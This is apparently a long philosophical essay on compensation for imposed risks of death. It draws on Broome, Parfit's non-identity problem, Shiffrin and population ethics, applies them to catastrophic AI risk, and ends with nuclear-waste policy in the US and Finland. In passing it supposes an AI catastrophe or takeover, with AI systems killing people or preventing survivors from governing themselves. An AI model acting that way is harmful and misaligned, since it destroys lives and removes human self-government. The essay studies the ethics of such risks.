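Information about who bears the risk can change the verdict even if nobody faces certain death. In Hammitt and Treich's model, suppose two people each have $1 million and would otherwise be sure to survive. A project gives each $120,000 and exposes them to an average risk of death of 10%. If neither knows more than that, each needs about $111,000 in compensation, and the project passes. If they learn that one bears a 20% risk and the other none, the expected number of deaths is the same, but the person at risk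 needs $250,000. That is more than the project's total benefit of $240,000, so the project fails.

### The economists' replies

Michael Jones-Lee, James Buchanan and Roger Faith, and Alan Williams all published replies to Broome in 1979, which Hammitt and Treich describe as critical papers that take up many of the issues he raised. *Life and Death Choices* sets out two responses to the paradox. One is to call the valuation after the event interesting but irrelevant, because society often has to decide before it can know who will live or die. Society may indeed not know who will die, but this response misses Broome's point that the government already knows someone will.

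The reply is stronger for a risk that may kill nobody. Like the taxi passengers paid before the jump, people paid in advance for a 1% risk from AI would probably live to enjoy the money. But a compensation test is supposed to guarantee that nobody ends up worse off, and a catastrophe would leave everyone worse off, so AI fails the test too.

The textbook's other suggestion is to measure gains and losses in welfare, or utility, instead of money. In its example, a hundred identical people choose whether to take $15,000 each in exchange for one extra death among them. Their total utility is 13,676 if they accept and 12,649 if they refuse, whether it is calculated before or after the victim is known, so the paradox disappears. But the higher total shows at most that the project does more good than harm. It doesn't show that anyone has compensated the person who dies.

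### What Broome concludes

Broome does not conclude that a life is infinitely valuable, or that governments should never build tunnels. A project that passes the test is good if the gainers pay, but one that fails may still be an improvement on balance, because failure shows only that somebody will end up worse off. He imagines running the test with roses instead of money. No number of roses would compensate someone for a serious loss, so many projects would have an infinite cost in roses, and some would still be worth doing. Money can compensate for more losses than roses can, but it still cannot measure how bad a death is.

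Broome keeps this conclusion in a later lecture, *How to value a person's life* (2022), and explains more clearly what goes wrong. He says that the badness of a risk of death is proportional to its probability, but the sum people require to accept it is not, because money becomes less useful to them as their chance of dying grows. That sum is therefore an inconsistent measure of how bad a risk is. Exposing 10,000 similar people to a 1 in 10,000 risk is as bad as exposing one person to certain death, apart from fairness, which favours spreading the risk. By the same reasoning, a 1% risk of death for eight billion people is as bad as 80 million certain deaths, before counting anything else that would be lost if humanity died out.

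Economists often insist that they are valuing small risks and not lives, and Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *How to value a life* makes the same point. Broome rejects the distinction in *The Value of Life in the Social Cost of Carbon* (2024). He argues that a risk is bad only because of what it is a risk of, so anyone who puts a value on a risk of death implicitly values the death too. In 1978 he thought it quite wrong to value lives by the prices people put on risks, but by 2022 he thought those prices were useful if economists adjusted them for how much money is worth to each person.

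The 2024 paper also argues against a weaker version of the compensation test, the Kaldor–Hicks criterion, which requires only that the gainers *could* compensate the losers. Broome imagines a rich man, Dives, who dislikes seeing the hovel of poor Lazarus from his castle. Dives would be willing to pay enough to make Lazarus glad to move to a worse neighbourhood. If he moves Lazarus and pays nothing, the change passes the criterion, though it makes a poor man's life worse for the sake of a slightly better view. An AI developer would rely on the same criterion if he argued that the technology will make the world rich enough to compensate anyone it harms, but that wealth compensates the people who bear the risk only if someone pays it to them.

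### Whether a paid victim can still complain

The worker who took the $1,000 and died knew the odds and was free to refuse. Broome is right that the payment didn't prevent her from being harmed. It is less clear that anyone wronged her, because people who knowingly take a fair gamble can't usually object to losing. She would have a complaint if her employer, like the government that read the laboratory results, knew something it hadn't told her, or if it could have made the tunnel safer at little cost.

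Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, thinks a victim can still have a complaint even if he chose to be paid beforehand. Contractualism is T. M. Scanlon's theory that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principles that allowed it. Its supporters disagree about when to judge a risk. Ex ante contractualists look at each person's prospects before anything happens, and ex post contractualists look at the losses somebody will foreseeably bear.

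Endörfer gives the example of Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies. He is one of ten million people who live under flight paths and gain nothing from the flights, and each of them has a one in a million chance of losing an arm to falling debris. Airlines could pay $500,000 to everyone who is hit, which would make up for the injury, or pay all ten million people fifty cents in advance. Either scheme costs about $5 million, and each person's expected payment is the same. An ex ante contractualist therefore has no reason to prefer one to the other. But if Jeb lost his arm, it would be callous to tell him that the fifty cents had already compensated him.

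One response is that most people are cautious and would rather have the insurance. Endörfer answers that a large enough payment in advance, perhaps $10,000, would change their minds. That would cost $100 billion, or 20,000 times as much as compensating the injured. He replies that the extra cost to each person might be small if enough people contributed, and that contractualists do not add up small burdens on different people. That defence is hard to accept for such a wasteful scheme. His objection is more convincing if it rests only on the facts that Jeb is alive, the money would help him, and others could easily provide it.

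If the debris kills Jeb, it is no longer callous to have paid him only in advance, since no later payment could do him any good. Ex post contractualists must therefore ask whether to allow the activity at all. Endörfer thinks they should generally forbid it if someone is almost certain to die, unless a ban would also lead to deaths. Ambulances may break traffic rules because they save more people than they kill. Defenders of AI could make the same argument if the technology prevents more deaths than it causes, but they could not rely on higher incomes alone.

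Endörfer's account is less strict about uncertain catastrophes. He calls a harm foreseeable only if it is almost certain that at least one person will suffer it. Below that level, he allows that a harm may count for less the less likely it is. On this account, a flight path that will almost certainly kill one farmer is forbidden, while an AI model with a 2% chance of killing everybody may be permitted. This seems the wrong way round. Part of the answer is that Endörfer is writing about practices rather than single acts, and a long enough series of such releases would make a catastrophe almost certain.

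Both ways of judging risks have problems. In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen objects that ex ante views give moral weight to irrelevant information about who people are, an objection similar to Broome's about the sealed box. He proposes counting both the harms people suffer and the risks they have to live with. On that view, an advance payment might answer an exposed person's complaint about living under a threat, but not a victim's complaint about dying.

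### Setting a price for people not yet born

Nobody can ask future people what payment they would accept for a risk of death, so someone has to estimate it. A person born in 2060 will not have agreed to the risk, so she keeps all her grounds for complaint however generous the payment, unlike the worker, who gave up some of hers by accepting $1,000.

The payment also has to reach her early enough to benefit her. If she dies in a catastrophe at six, she gets nothing from a trust fund that opens when she is eighteen. The compensation must therefore be in place when she is born, in a form that benefits a small child, such as clean water or good medicine. Broome makes a similar point about old people, for whom money is worth less because they have less time to spend it.

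Estimating her price is no easier. When the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated the damage from carbon emissions in 2023, it assumed that what people will pay to reduce their risk of death is proportional to their country's income per head. Broome calculates that, on this assumption, one Swiss life counts for about as much as 20 Bangladeshi lives. The price of risk to future people would likewise depend on how rich they turn out to be. If incomes grew by 2% a year for fifty years, a risk priced at $1,000 today would be priced at about $2,700. If incomes fell, the price would fall too, so a generation that left its successors poorer would owe them less for endangering them.

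Broome would avoid this by measuring in years of healthy life, which are worth roughly the same to everyone. Suppose a future person has a 10% chance of dying in a catastrophe at forty instead of living to eighty. On average, she loses four healthy years to this risk. Calculated before her birth, a medical discovery that gave every survivor about four and a half extra years would make up for that loss. But the extra years come after eighty, so someone who died at forty would lose forty years and get none of the extra ones.

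## Parfit's risky energy policy: victims who owe their existence to the risk

The British philosopher Derek Parfit argued that people born long after a major decision would usually not have existed if earlier people had chosen differently. This threatens the idea of compensating them for a risk. Compensation for someone who dies at forty instead of eighty starts from the forty years she lost, which assumes that she would have existed whatever earlier people had chosen.

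In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984, pp. 371–372) imagines a community choosing between two energy policies, both completely safe for at least three centuries. The community chooses the Risky Policy, which gives it a somewhat higher standard of living for the next hundred years and involves burying nuclear waste where no earthquake will happen for the next few centuries. Many centuries later, an earthquake releases radiation that gives thousands of people an incurable disease. They feel no effects until it kills them at about forty, and their lives are worth living.

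### Why nobody seems to be worse off

The victims' distance in time does not make the case hard. In *The Non-Identity Problem*, the chapter that presents the case, Parfit imagines leaving broken glass in a wood, where it wounds a child a hundred years later. He has harmed that child, though she did not exist when he left the glass. He also rejects the view that morality covers only people who can harm or benefit one another, a view that would excuse any risk we impose on people who cannot affect us.

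The choice of energy policy affects who is born. Each person grew from a particular egg and sperm, so if your parents had conceived a child a month earlier or later, that child would have been somebody else. Policies change the timing of conceptions by changing where people work, whom they meet and how they spend their evenings. In his 1983 essay *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, Parfit mentions the British miners' strike of 1974, which made television close down an hour early and so altered the timing of thousands of conceptions. The effect spread as those children had children of their own. He asks how many people could truly say that they would have been born even if nobody had invented railways. After three centuries, he thinks, the community would contain nobody who would have been born whichever policy was chosen.

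The reasoning that seems to leave the victims without a complaint goes like this:

1. If the community had chosen the Safe Policy, the people whom the radiation kills would never have existed.
2. Their lives are worth living, so dying at forty is not worse for them than never existing.
3. In the sense that matters morally, harming someone means making her worse off than she would otherwise have been. The community has therefore not harmed them.
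4. Without the act there would have been no victim, so there is no loss for full compensation to make up.

The first three steps are Parfit's, and the fourth follows if one adds Nozick's standard of compensation. The victims' lack of consent does not give them a complaint either. Nobody can ask for their consent in advance, so Parfit suggests considering whether they would later regret the choice. They would regret dying young, but because they are glad to be alive, they would not wish the community had chosen differently.

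Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*, it became well known in the early 1980s through the work of Parfit, James Woodward and Gregory Kavka.

### Parfit's own conclusion

Parfit does not think the Risky Policy is acceptable. A catastrophe that kills thousands is plainly a bad effect, so he concludes that a choice can have bad effects without being worse for anybody. In the 1983 essay he compares the community with a technician who is too lazy to check a tank of nuclear waste. Two centuries later the tank leaks and kills thousands. Checking it would hardly have changed who was born, so the technician's victims are worse off because of him. Parfit is inclined to think that the objection to the community's choice is just as strong as the objection to the technician's.

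He supports this with a choice between two medical programmes. One would test women during pregnancy for a condition that disables the child, and treat it. The other would look for a different condition, with the same effect on the child, in women who are planning to conceive, and advise those who have it to wait two months until it passes. Each would lead to 1,000 more healthy births a year, and there is money for only one. Cancelling the first would leave 1,000 children a year worse off than they would have been, but cancelling the second would leave no child worse off, because the women would have had different children if they had waited. Parfit judges the two programmes equally worthwhile, and calls this the No-Difference View. He knew some people who rejected it, but more who accepted it.

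Those who accept the No-Difference View need a principle on which an outcome can be worse without being worse for anyone. Parfit proposes Q: if the same number of people would live either way, it is worse if those who live are worse off than those who would have lived. He wrote that if no such principle could be found, it might be better to hide the non-identity problem from officials deciding on nuclear energy, because they would be more likely to decide well if they believed that a catastrophe would be worse for its victims.

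Under Q, a bequest can still matter, though no longer as compensation to a victim. Suppose that ten million people live in the region when the earthquake comes, and that 5,000 of them each lose forty years of life. The total loss is 200,000 years, or about a week per inhabitant. If the community had also left behind medical knowledge that lengthened everyone else's life by slightly more than a week, the average life would be as long as under the Safe Policy. If Q is read as comparing averages, the objection to the Risky Policy then disappears. But the 5,000 still die at forty, and none of them gets the extra week.

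Woollard, in *Have We Solved the Non-Identity Problem?*, is also reluctant to rest the whole objection on Q, with good reason. Most people think it worse to injure someone than to miss a chance to improve the world. Q compares only how well off people are in each outcome, so it leaves out that the community's waste killed people.

### Existence as the payment

A defender of the Risky Policy might say that it has already compensated its victims, because they owe their lives to it. Parfit describes a surgeon who saves an unconscious patient from blindness but leaves a scar on her face. The surgeon deserves no blame, since he could not ask her and knows that the benefit clearly outweighs the harm. Parfit thinks that if causing someone to exist can benefit her, the community is in the surgeon's position towards the people it kills, and has given them a "fully compensating benefit" (p. 374). If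 it cannot, the policy is not worse for them, but it does not benefit them either. He thinks either view is defensible. The usual argument that existence cannot be a benefit is that something benefits a person only if going without it would have been worse for her, and never existing is not worse for anybody.

Even if existence is a benefit, it is a strange form of compensation. Kavka imagined a couple who accept money from a rich man to conceive a child and hand him over as a slave. They would not otherwise have had him, and his life, though bad, is worth living. If existence could compensate for harms, the couple would have compensated the boy for his slavery before he was born. The idea would also excuse people who never thought of conferring a benefit. Most people alive today would not exist without the First World War, but nobody would count that towards what the generals who prolonged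 it owed.

The surgeon's defence also depends on his having no way to save the patient's sight without scarring her. The community can defend its original choice in a similar way, since these people could not have existed under the Safe Policy, but that defence does not cover everything it does afterwards. Suppose it could leave a warning at the burial site that nobody would read until the ground began to move. The warning would hardly change who was born in the meantime, so failing to leave it would be worse for the people who die, just as the technician's laziness was. Similarly, an AI developer's decision to build advanced AI at all may change who is born, but hiding a known fault in a finished system does so far less, so the developer cannot excuse it by saying that the victims owe their existence to it. The difference is one of degree, because a precaution expensive enough to change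 how people live would also change which children they had.

### Woodward and the right that a benefit does not cancel

In a 1986 paper also called "The Non-Identity Problem", Woodward argued that an act can violate a person's rights even if it leaves him better off on balance. In one of his examples, an airline refuses to sell a man a ticket because of his race, and the plane crashes, killing everyone on board. The man is alive because of the refusal, but the airline has still wronged him. Woodward's other example is the psychiatrist Viktor Frankl, who believed that he had gained in depth and understanding from his years in Nazi concentration camps. Even if Frankl's life as a whole went better as a result, the Nazis violated his rights.

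If Woodward is right, the people the radiation kills have a complaint that does not depend on comparing their lives with non-existence. *Whose Problem Is Non-Identity?* (2015) makes a similar point about the claims people have on one another. A wrongdoer treats someone as a mere means, even without intending to violate her claims, if he foresees the violation as a side effect of his project and discounts her claims by going ahead.

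Parfit had argued in 1984 that rights alone could not solve the problem, and he kept to this view in *Comments* (1986), which the journal *Ethics* printed directly after Woodward's paper. One of his earlier examples is relevant to the airline case. A drunk driver causes a crash in which you lose a leg. A year later war breaks out, and the injury saves you from being conscripted and killed. Parfit says the driver is still to blame, because he could have predicted only the harm, not the benefit. A community that understands the non-identity problem isn't relying on luck in this way, since it knows that its choice won't be worse for the victims. The airline resembles the driver. If its clerk had known that the plane would crash, refusing the ticket would have saved the man's life, and it would be harder to say which right the refusal violated. The Frankl example holds up better, because a camp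 commandant who foresaw that Frankl would become wiser would still have had no right to imprison him.

Parfit's main reply is that the holders of a right might waive it. After a politician welcomed a fall in teenage pregnancies, a middle-aged man wrote angrily to *The Times*. His mother had been fourteen when she had him, and his early years had been hard, but he was glad to be alive. Parfit thinks that if someone told this man his mother had violated his right to a good start in life, he could answer that he waived it. Victims of the Risky Policy might do the same, though Parfit admits that some might not, and that their rights would then provide some objection to the policy.

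Parfit probably concedes too little. Waiving a right means giving up any claim based on it, and a person can be glad that something happened without doing that. A miner may be glad he took the job, because he met his wife there, and still expect the company to pay for his damaged lungs. Similarly, a woman dying of radiation at forty could be glad of the choice that led to her birth and still think the people who made it should have left money for her treatment.

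Parfit's other argument is stronger but concerns a different question. Jane has a disease that will kill her painlessly at about forty, and any child she has will inherit it. Ruth has a similar disease that kills only males. She could pay for in vitro fertilisation and be certain of having a daughter, but she saves the money and has a son who will die at about forty. The objection to Ruth's choice is clearly stronger, though her son fares no worse than Jane's child. Parfit concludes that this objection must rest partly on the other child Ruth could have had, and that the Risky Policy is like her choice (pp. 375–376). This shows that rights cannot be the whole objection. But compensation is a matter between the people who act and those who actually live with the result, and on that matter Parfit's argument does not refute Woodward's claim.

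The amount owed is harder to determine. The man without a ticket has lost nothing that money could restore, so an apology might be fitting. A victim of the radiation can compare her life with that of a neighbour who escaped the disease and lives forty years longer. Woodward's argument therefore gives her a claim that no bequest could fully meet.

### Gold from the sky

In a 1999 paper on lawsuits over wrongful life, the legal philosopher Seana Shiffrin questioned whether a large benefit excuses a harm that the victim never agreed to. She imagines a rich man, Wealthy, who wants to share his fortune with the people of a neighbouring island. They are already comfortably off, and he is not allowed to land there or contact them. So he flies over and drops cubes of gold worth $5 million each, taking care not to hit anyone. One cube breaks the arm of a man called Unlucky, who keeps the gold and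 admits he is better off overall. In Nozick's example $2,000 fully covered a broken arm, and Unlucky received 2,500 times as much. Shiffrin thinks Wealthy has still wronged him.

Her explanation depends on the kind of benefit involved. A rescuer may break an unconscious man's arm if that is the only way to save him from something worse, but not to give him a superb memory, even if he would later enjoy having it. The memory is a pure benefit, a good that neither removes nor prevents a harm. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, finds a similar difference when the benefit goes to somebody else. A driver may slightly endanger pedestrians to rush an injured person to hospital, but not to make another person's pleasure more intense. Knutsson suggests that existence with positive well-being may be a pure benefit. If it is, the Risky Policy is closer to Wealthy's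 flight than to surgery, because being born does not save anyone from harm.

The distinction faces several objections. Pure benefits may be rare, since even entertainment relieves boredom and convenience relieves frustration, as Knutsson points out. Small harms also seem to be an exception. If the cube had only bruised Unlucky's toe, few people would think he had much of a grievance after receiving $5 million, which suggests that pure benefits count for something, though less than rescues. The distinction also seems to condemn too much, since every parent exposes a child to pain and eventual death for the sake of a life the child didn't need. Shiffrin accepts that having children is morally more problematic than people usually think, but does not argue that it is always wrong.

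A further objection is that Unlucky already had a healthy arm and a settled life when the gold fell, and Wealthy interfered with both, whereas the victims of the Risky Policy had no earlier life to interfere with. Shiffrin can answer that she counts conditions such as pain, disability and early death as harms because of what they are like for the person who undergoes them, even if that person was never better off. This is plausible for someone in constant pain from birth, but less obvious for people who feel no ill effects until they are forty and whose misfortune is the absence of later years.

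For AI, much then depends on how the technology benefits the people it endangers. If it cures a disease that would otherwise kill a woman born in 2060, she is more like the rescued man. If she would have been comfortable and healthy anyway, the extra wealth is more like the gold that Wealthy drops from the sky. AI companies also lack one of Wealthy's excuses, because he gives his fortune away and they hope to make one. Knutsson regards a risk as more objectionable when the person who decides on it stands to gain and somebody else bears the danger.

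### People who never exist

Kavka's slave, Ruth's son and the people poisoned by the waste all exist, but extinction would also prevent everyone who would have come later from existing. Parfit's *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles* separates that loss from the deaths that would normally go with it by imagining that people discover how to live for a thousand years, but in a way that leaves them unable to have children. Everyone chooses the long life, and human history ends when the last of them dies. Pessimists would see nothing wrong with this, because they think it cruel to bring people into a world of suffering. Parfit found that view fairly plausible for earlier centuries, but he thought that our successors would be able to prevent most suffering.

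Nobody could be compensated for generations that never came to exist. A court could not list the claimants, because countless people might have lived and no particular people among them were going to. Philosophers draw opposite conclusions from this.

One view is that nobody owes the missing generations anything. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns defended it in 2017 using Scanlon's contractualist test of reasonable rejection. A person who never exists has no point of view from which to reject anything, so extinction cannot wrong her. Finneron-Burns still thinks extinction would be wrong if it brought people early or painful deaths, or left the last generation in despair. On her account, a company whose AI killed everybody would have wronged only the eight billion people it killed. In Parfit's story of the thousand-year lives, where everybody chooses freely, extinction might not be wrong at all.

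Johann Frick, writing in the same year, agreed that possible people have no claim to be created, but he denied that this makes their absence unimportant. He thinks humanity is valuable in itself, much as a language or a species may be, and that people who value such a thing have reason to preserve it. On this view, no payment could make up for the loss if humanity went extinct, but nobody would be owed one. Frick's argument gives people a reason to keep humanity going, but much less reason to care whether ten million or ten billion people are alive in the year 3000.

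### Are extra people neutral?

Finneron-Burns's position appeals to the common thought that making people's lives better matters but adding more people does not. In the philosopher Jan Narveson's words, we are "neutral about making happy people". Broome (2005) shares this intuition in *Should We Value Population?* but argues that nobody can hold it consistently as a view about what is good.

If adding a child were exactly as good as not adding her, whether her life scored 50 or 60 for how well it goes, then a world where she scores 50 would be exactly as good as one where she scores 60. That is false, so "neutral" cannot mean "equally good". It might instead describe two options that are too different to rank, like those of Sartre's student, who had to choose between looking after his mother and leaving to fight for France.

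Broome shows that this version fails too. Suppose a man's life scores 80. Adding a woman whose life scores 40 is neutral, so it makes the world no worse. Now change their lives so that he scores 60 and she scores 70. Most people would call this an improvement, because the total is higher and the worse-off person gains. The final world is therefore not worse than the first, even though the man has lost 20 points and the only other change is the presence of a woman who was supposed to make no difference. Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy" because it cancels out real harms. Climate change will alter the number of people who ever live, so greedy neutrality would probably cancel out the tens of millions of deaths he expects from it and make climate change neither good nor bad. He finds this absurd and gives up the intuition. He concludes that at most one level of well-being is neutral,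 and that adding a life above that level makes the world better while adding one below it makes the world worse.

The same reasoning is even more obviously absurd when applied to extinction. An AI that killed everyone would cause eight billion deaths and prevent the birth of all their descendants. If the absence of those descendants were neutral in the greedy sense, it could cancel the badness of the deaths.

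Broome thinks a couple might make the world better by having a child, yet do nothing wrong by deciding against it, so he does not conclude that people must have as many children as possible. He allows that societies, too, may have no responsibility for the size of the population, and he says nobody yet knows whether adding people is good or bad overall. His argument undermines the claim that missing generations cannot be a loss, but it does not settle whether anybody owes anything for them.

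On the total view, the loss is as large as it could be. This is the theory that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of well-being, so every happy life that never happens counts in full. If 10<sup>16</sup> people might yet live on Earth, as Bostrom estimated, extinction would lose them all, with nobody left to make it good. Supporters of the total view therefore often treat extinction as something to prevent at almost any cost. Their theory in fact permits more gambling than this suggests. Suppose that AI brings a 1% chance of extinction, and otherwise improves the whole of the future by a proportion *g*. The expected value of the gamble equals that of a future without AI when

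0.99 × (1 + *g*) = 1, so that *g* = 1/99, or about 1%.

Any larger improvement, if it lasted, would make the gamble worth taking. But if people could get the same improvement more safely by waiting, a delay that lost a thousandth of the future's value would be much better than a 1% chance of losing all of it. Either way, the improvement would go to people who exist in the good outcome, so it would outweigh the loss without compensating anyone for it.

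The total view has two other awkward consequences. Parfit showed that it leads to the Repugnant Conclusion, that a large enough population whose lives were barely worth living would be better than a smaller one whose lives were excellent. Shulman and Thornley add that a government that treated the absence of future generations as an overwhelming loss would have to demand extreme sacrifices from the living for tiny reductions in risk, which they think voters would never accept.

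### Claims after an AI catastrophe

The non-identity problem does not apply to people who are already alive, so their complaint about an AI catastrophe would be as straightforward as that of the technician's victims. The case is different for somebody born in 2045, because by then AI may have changed where her parents worked and whether they met, much faster than a change of fuel would have.

Suppose that she has a brother born in 2026, and that both die in a catastrophe in 2060. If only people who are worse off have a claim, the developers owe something for his death but nothing for hers. The more thoroughly they transformed society, the sooner they would stop owing anything to people born later. That would be hard to explain to her parents, and it is a good reason to prefer Woodward's account, on which the developers have violated her rights as well as his. A bequest that improved her life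 before 2060 would then partly pay what they owe her, whereas on the other view it would be a gift.

Defenders of AI sometimes say that without it some other disaster would wipe out humanity. If they are right, the present generation is in Jane's position. It can have only endangered descendants or none, and later people could object to little. If humanity could wait and build the technology more safely, it is in Ruth's position. The non-identity argument cannot settle which position humanity is in.

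Survivors of an AI takeover might have lost things that are hard to replace. Parfit thinks that people have no right to a share of any particular resource, and that the most they could claim is an equal range of opportunities or an equally high quality of life. A bequest of wealth and medicine might give survivors comfort and long lives, but it could not give them the opportunity to govern themselves if the AI systems in control prevented it.

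If their lives were not worth living, existence would not benefit them, and the second step in the argument that they have no complaint would fail. In *Compensation for Wrongful Life*, McMahan considers children born with such lives and notes that the conditions that make their lives so bad can sometimes be improved. Survivors with such lives would benefit far more from that kind of help than from an inheritance, provided that someone was left who was free to give it.

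## Nuclear waste: leaving money, a sealed repository and a residual risk

In Parfit's thought experiment, a community buries its nuclear waste where an earthquake later releases it. Governments have been accumulating such waste since the 1940s, and their rules for it are the most developed official attempt to be fair to people living thousands of years from now.

Most of the danger comes from spent fuel, which is uranium that a reactor has used until it is no longer economical to run on. American reactor sites held about 99,000 metric tons of it by May 2026, and the total grows by about 2,200 tons a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026). Taebi and Kloosterman estimate in *To Recycle or Not to Recycle* (2007) that spent fuel takes about 200,000 years to become no more toxic than the uranium ore it came from. The people who used the electricity will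 be dead for nearly all of that time, and the people who live with the waste can do nothing to them in return.

### Guarding the waste or sealing it

Almost all of America's spent fuel is in storage. Plant operators cool it for several years in pools of water and then move it to dry casks, which stand on concrete or in bunkers. This works as long as somebody keeps guarding and repairing the site. For disposal, engineers put the fuel in tunnels several hundred metres down in stable rock and fill in the tunnels, after which the site is supposed to need no guarding or repair.

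Storage lets later people choose what to do with the waste. They may find a better way to get rid of it, or want to use its uranium and plutonium as fuel. But they also have to pay for the storage and can never neglect it. Disposal spares them the upkeep but is hard to reverse, and there is still a small chance that the canisters will leak or that somebody will drill into them by accident.

In 1995 the waste committee of the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, which advises the governments of industrialised countries, published a collective opinion in favour of disposal. The committee thought it wrong to rely on guards, because societies may not remain stable and people who live near a waste store get used to it and ignore the danger. It also considered a "rolling present", in which each generation need only give the next one the skills and money to deal with the waste. It replied that a generation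 that puts off disposal because storage is cheaper should expect the next to do the same, and then nobody would ever do the work.

The philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette argues against permanent burial in *Burying Uncertainty* (1993). She says that geologists cannot reliably predict how a site will behave for 10,000 years, and that the people who would bear the risk of a wrong prediction have not consented to it. She would instead keep the waste in monitored, retrievable storage for about a century. Her point about prediction is stronger than her point about consent, because people born near the stores in 2100 will not have agreed to them either. But they could at least do something about the waste, which someone living above a leaking repository in the year 9000 may not be able to do.

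In practice the two sides disagree less than they seem to. The Nuclear Energy Agency's committee allows a country to wait for decades after the last canister goes in before it seals the tunnels. After that, people could still dig the waste up, much as they mine toxic ores, though it would be difficult and expensive. So people in the next century would probably make the final decision about sealing, and people in later millennia would have to live with the result.

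### A limit on the dose

The committee's principles are mostly about risk. The committee holds that people who produce waste should pay for managing it and should give later generations at least the level of safety acceptable today. It sees no ethical basis for discounting future damage to health, that is, for counting a death less because it happens later. The International Atomic Energy Agency's principles, printed with the opinion, similarly require that predicted health effects on future generations be no greater than would be acceptable now, and that the waste impose no "undue burdens" on them.

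The United States applied such principles to Yucca Mountain, the Nevada site that Congress chose for its repository, by setting numerical limits on radiation dose. The Environmental Protection Agency's first rule, in 2001, covered 10,000 years. A federal appeals court struck down that cut-off in 2004 because the National Academy of Sciences had advised the agency to cover the period of greatest risk, which might come much later. The revised rule of 2008 limits the dose to 15 millirem a year for the first 10,000 years and 100 millirem a year after that, up to one million years. An average American receives about 300 millirem a year from natural sources. The limits apply to a hypothetical person who lives near the site, eats local food and drinks two litres of well water a day.

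It is possible to work out roughly what these limits allow. Radiation experts commonly assume that 100,000 millirem adds about 5 percentage points to a person's chance of a fatal cancer, and that smaller doses add proportionally less. Someone who received the maximum dose every year for 70 years would then face these added risks:

| Period | Yearly limit | Dose over 70 years | Added risk of fatal cancer |
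|---|---|---|---|
| First 10,000 years | 15 millirem | 1,050 millirem | About 1 in 1,900 |
| 10,000 to one million years | 100 millirem | 7,000 millirem | About 1 in 290 |

The rule therefore lets people in the distant future face almost seven times as much risk as people in the nearer future. Defenders can point out that 100 millirem a year is also the current American limit on public exposure from a licensed nuclear facility. They can add that predictions become less certain over such long periods, but uncertainty about the dose is a poor reason to give people less protection.

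These rules cap the risk that remains after mitigation, but none of them promises compensation. A person who developed cancer after a dose within the limit would have no claim on anyone. At the tunnel workers' price of $10 million per statistical life, a lifetime of exposure at the higher limit would call for a payment of about $35,000 in advance, but the American rules provide for no such payment. The Nuclear Energy Agency's committee doubted that invested money would even cover the cost of managing the waste many generations later, so it preferred to develop the technology and find the sites within the lifetimes of people now alive.

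### Fifty-one billion dollars and no repository

Paying for nuclear waste disposal in advance has proved easier than carrying it out. The Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 made the federal government responsible for disposing of spent fuel from commercial reactors, starting no later than 1998. In return, reactor owners paid into a Nuclear Waste Fund, at a rate of 0.1 cent per kilowatt-hour according to Electricity Forum's *Nuclear industry sues DOE over waste fee*. A household that used 10,000 kilowatt-hours of nuclear electricity a year would have contributed $10. The people who benefited from the electricity therefore paid for disposal long before the waste could harm anyone far in the future.

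In 1987 Congress made Yucca Mountain the only candidate site. Nevada opposed it, the Obama administration announced that it would halt the project, and Congress has provided no new money for it since the 2010 budget. State regulators and the nuclear industry went to court over the fee charged for waste disposal, since nobody was providing that service. In November 2013 the court ruled that the Department of Energy could not justify the fee without an identifiable plan for the waste (Cawley 2015, testimony to Congress). In May 2014 the department stopped collecting the fee, which had brought in about $750 million a year.

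According to the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Waste Fund (NWF) Annual Financial Report Summary*, the fund held $51.4 billion on 30 September 2025. Since 1983 it had received $21.8 billion from reactor owners and $37.3 billion from interest, investment gains and other revenues. The waste programme had spent $11.5 billion, including $7.5 billion on Yucca Mountain and other work on a first repository. In fiscal year 2025 the fund earned $1.9 billion and the programme spent $22 million. The department's *Nuclear Waste Disposal*, a budget request for 2027, would take only $12 million from the fund.

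Meanwhile the government has been paying for its failure to collect the fuel. Larson (2026), in *Nuclear Waste Storage Sites In The United States*, reports that the government had paid reactor owners $12.2 billion in settlements and court judgments by September 2025. This money comes from the Treasury's Judgment Fund, not the waste fund. In 2024 the Department of Energy estimated that the government would owe another $37.6 billion to $44.5 billion. This compensation has gone to companies for the cost of keeping the waste, and none has gone to people who may be exposed to it later. The waste is now at 80 sites, 26 of which have no working reactor.

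The terms for new reactors are weaker. Bowen and Ponangi (2026), in *How an Amended DOE Contract for Nuclear Waste Will Affect New Reactors*, explain that the government need not finish collecting a new reactor's fuel until ten years after its licence expires. With a 40-year licence and the usual 20-year extension, a reactor that opened in 2030 could keep its fuel on site until 2100. If the government misses that deadline, the contract limits damages to $5 million a year in 2008 dollars, and the government may owe nothing if Congress caused the delay. Bowen and Ponangi think the foreseeable result is that future generations will have to deal with the waste.

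Progress now depends on finding somewhere willing to take the fuel. Two private companies obtained federal licences for temporary stores in Texas and New Mexico, but reportedly do not plan to build them against the states' objections. In January 2026 the Department of Energy invited states to host "Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses", which could include storage and disposal. Twenty-six states applied, and in July the department named Idaho, Louisiana, Oklahoma, Tennessee and Utah as finalists. Tennessee has said it is willing to look into whether its geology would suit a permanent repository. Congress has still not authorised any site except Yucca Mountain.

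### Finland's repository

On 22 October 2026 Finland granted the world's first operating licence for a permanent spent fuel repository, Onkalo, on the island of Olkiluoto. Construction began 22 years earlier, according to eNCA's *Finland grants licence for world's first nuclear waste repository* (2026). Posiva, the company that runs Onkalo, will seal fuel from Finland's reactors in iron and copper canisters and place them in tunnels 400 to 450 metres underground. Xinhua's *Finnish regulator backs operating license for world's 1st spent nuclear fuel repository* (2026) reports that the regulator and its outside experts had spent more than 250 person-years supervising and assessing the project since 2000.

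Posiva has not buried any spent fuel there yet. The regulator must inspect the facility first, and World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026) says there is no detailed schedule for starting. The company may dispose of up to 6,500 metric tons of uranium in about 3,300 canisters, with no more than 60 a year. It expects to continue until the 2120s, then fill in the tunnels and close the site. After that, the state will be responsible for the fuel. Posiva must keep the essential records for the state to use.

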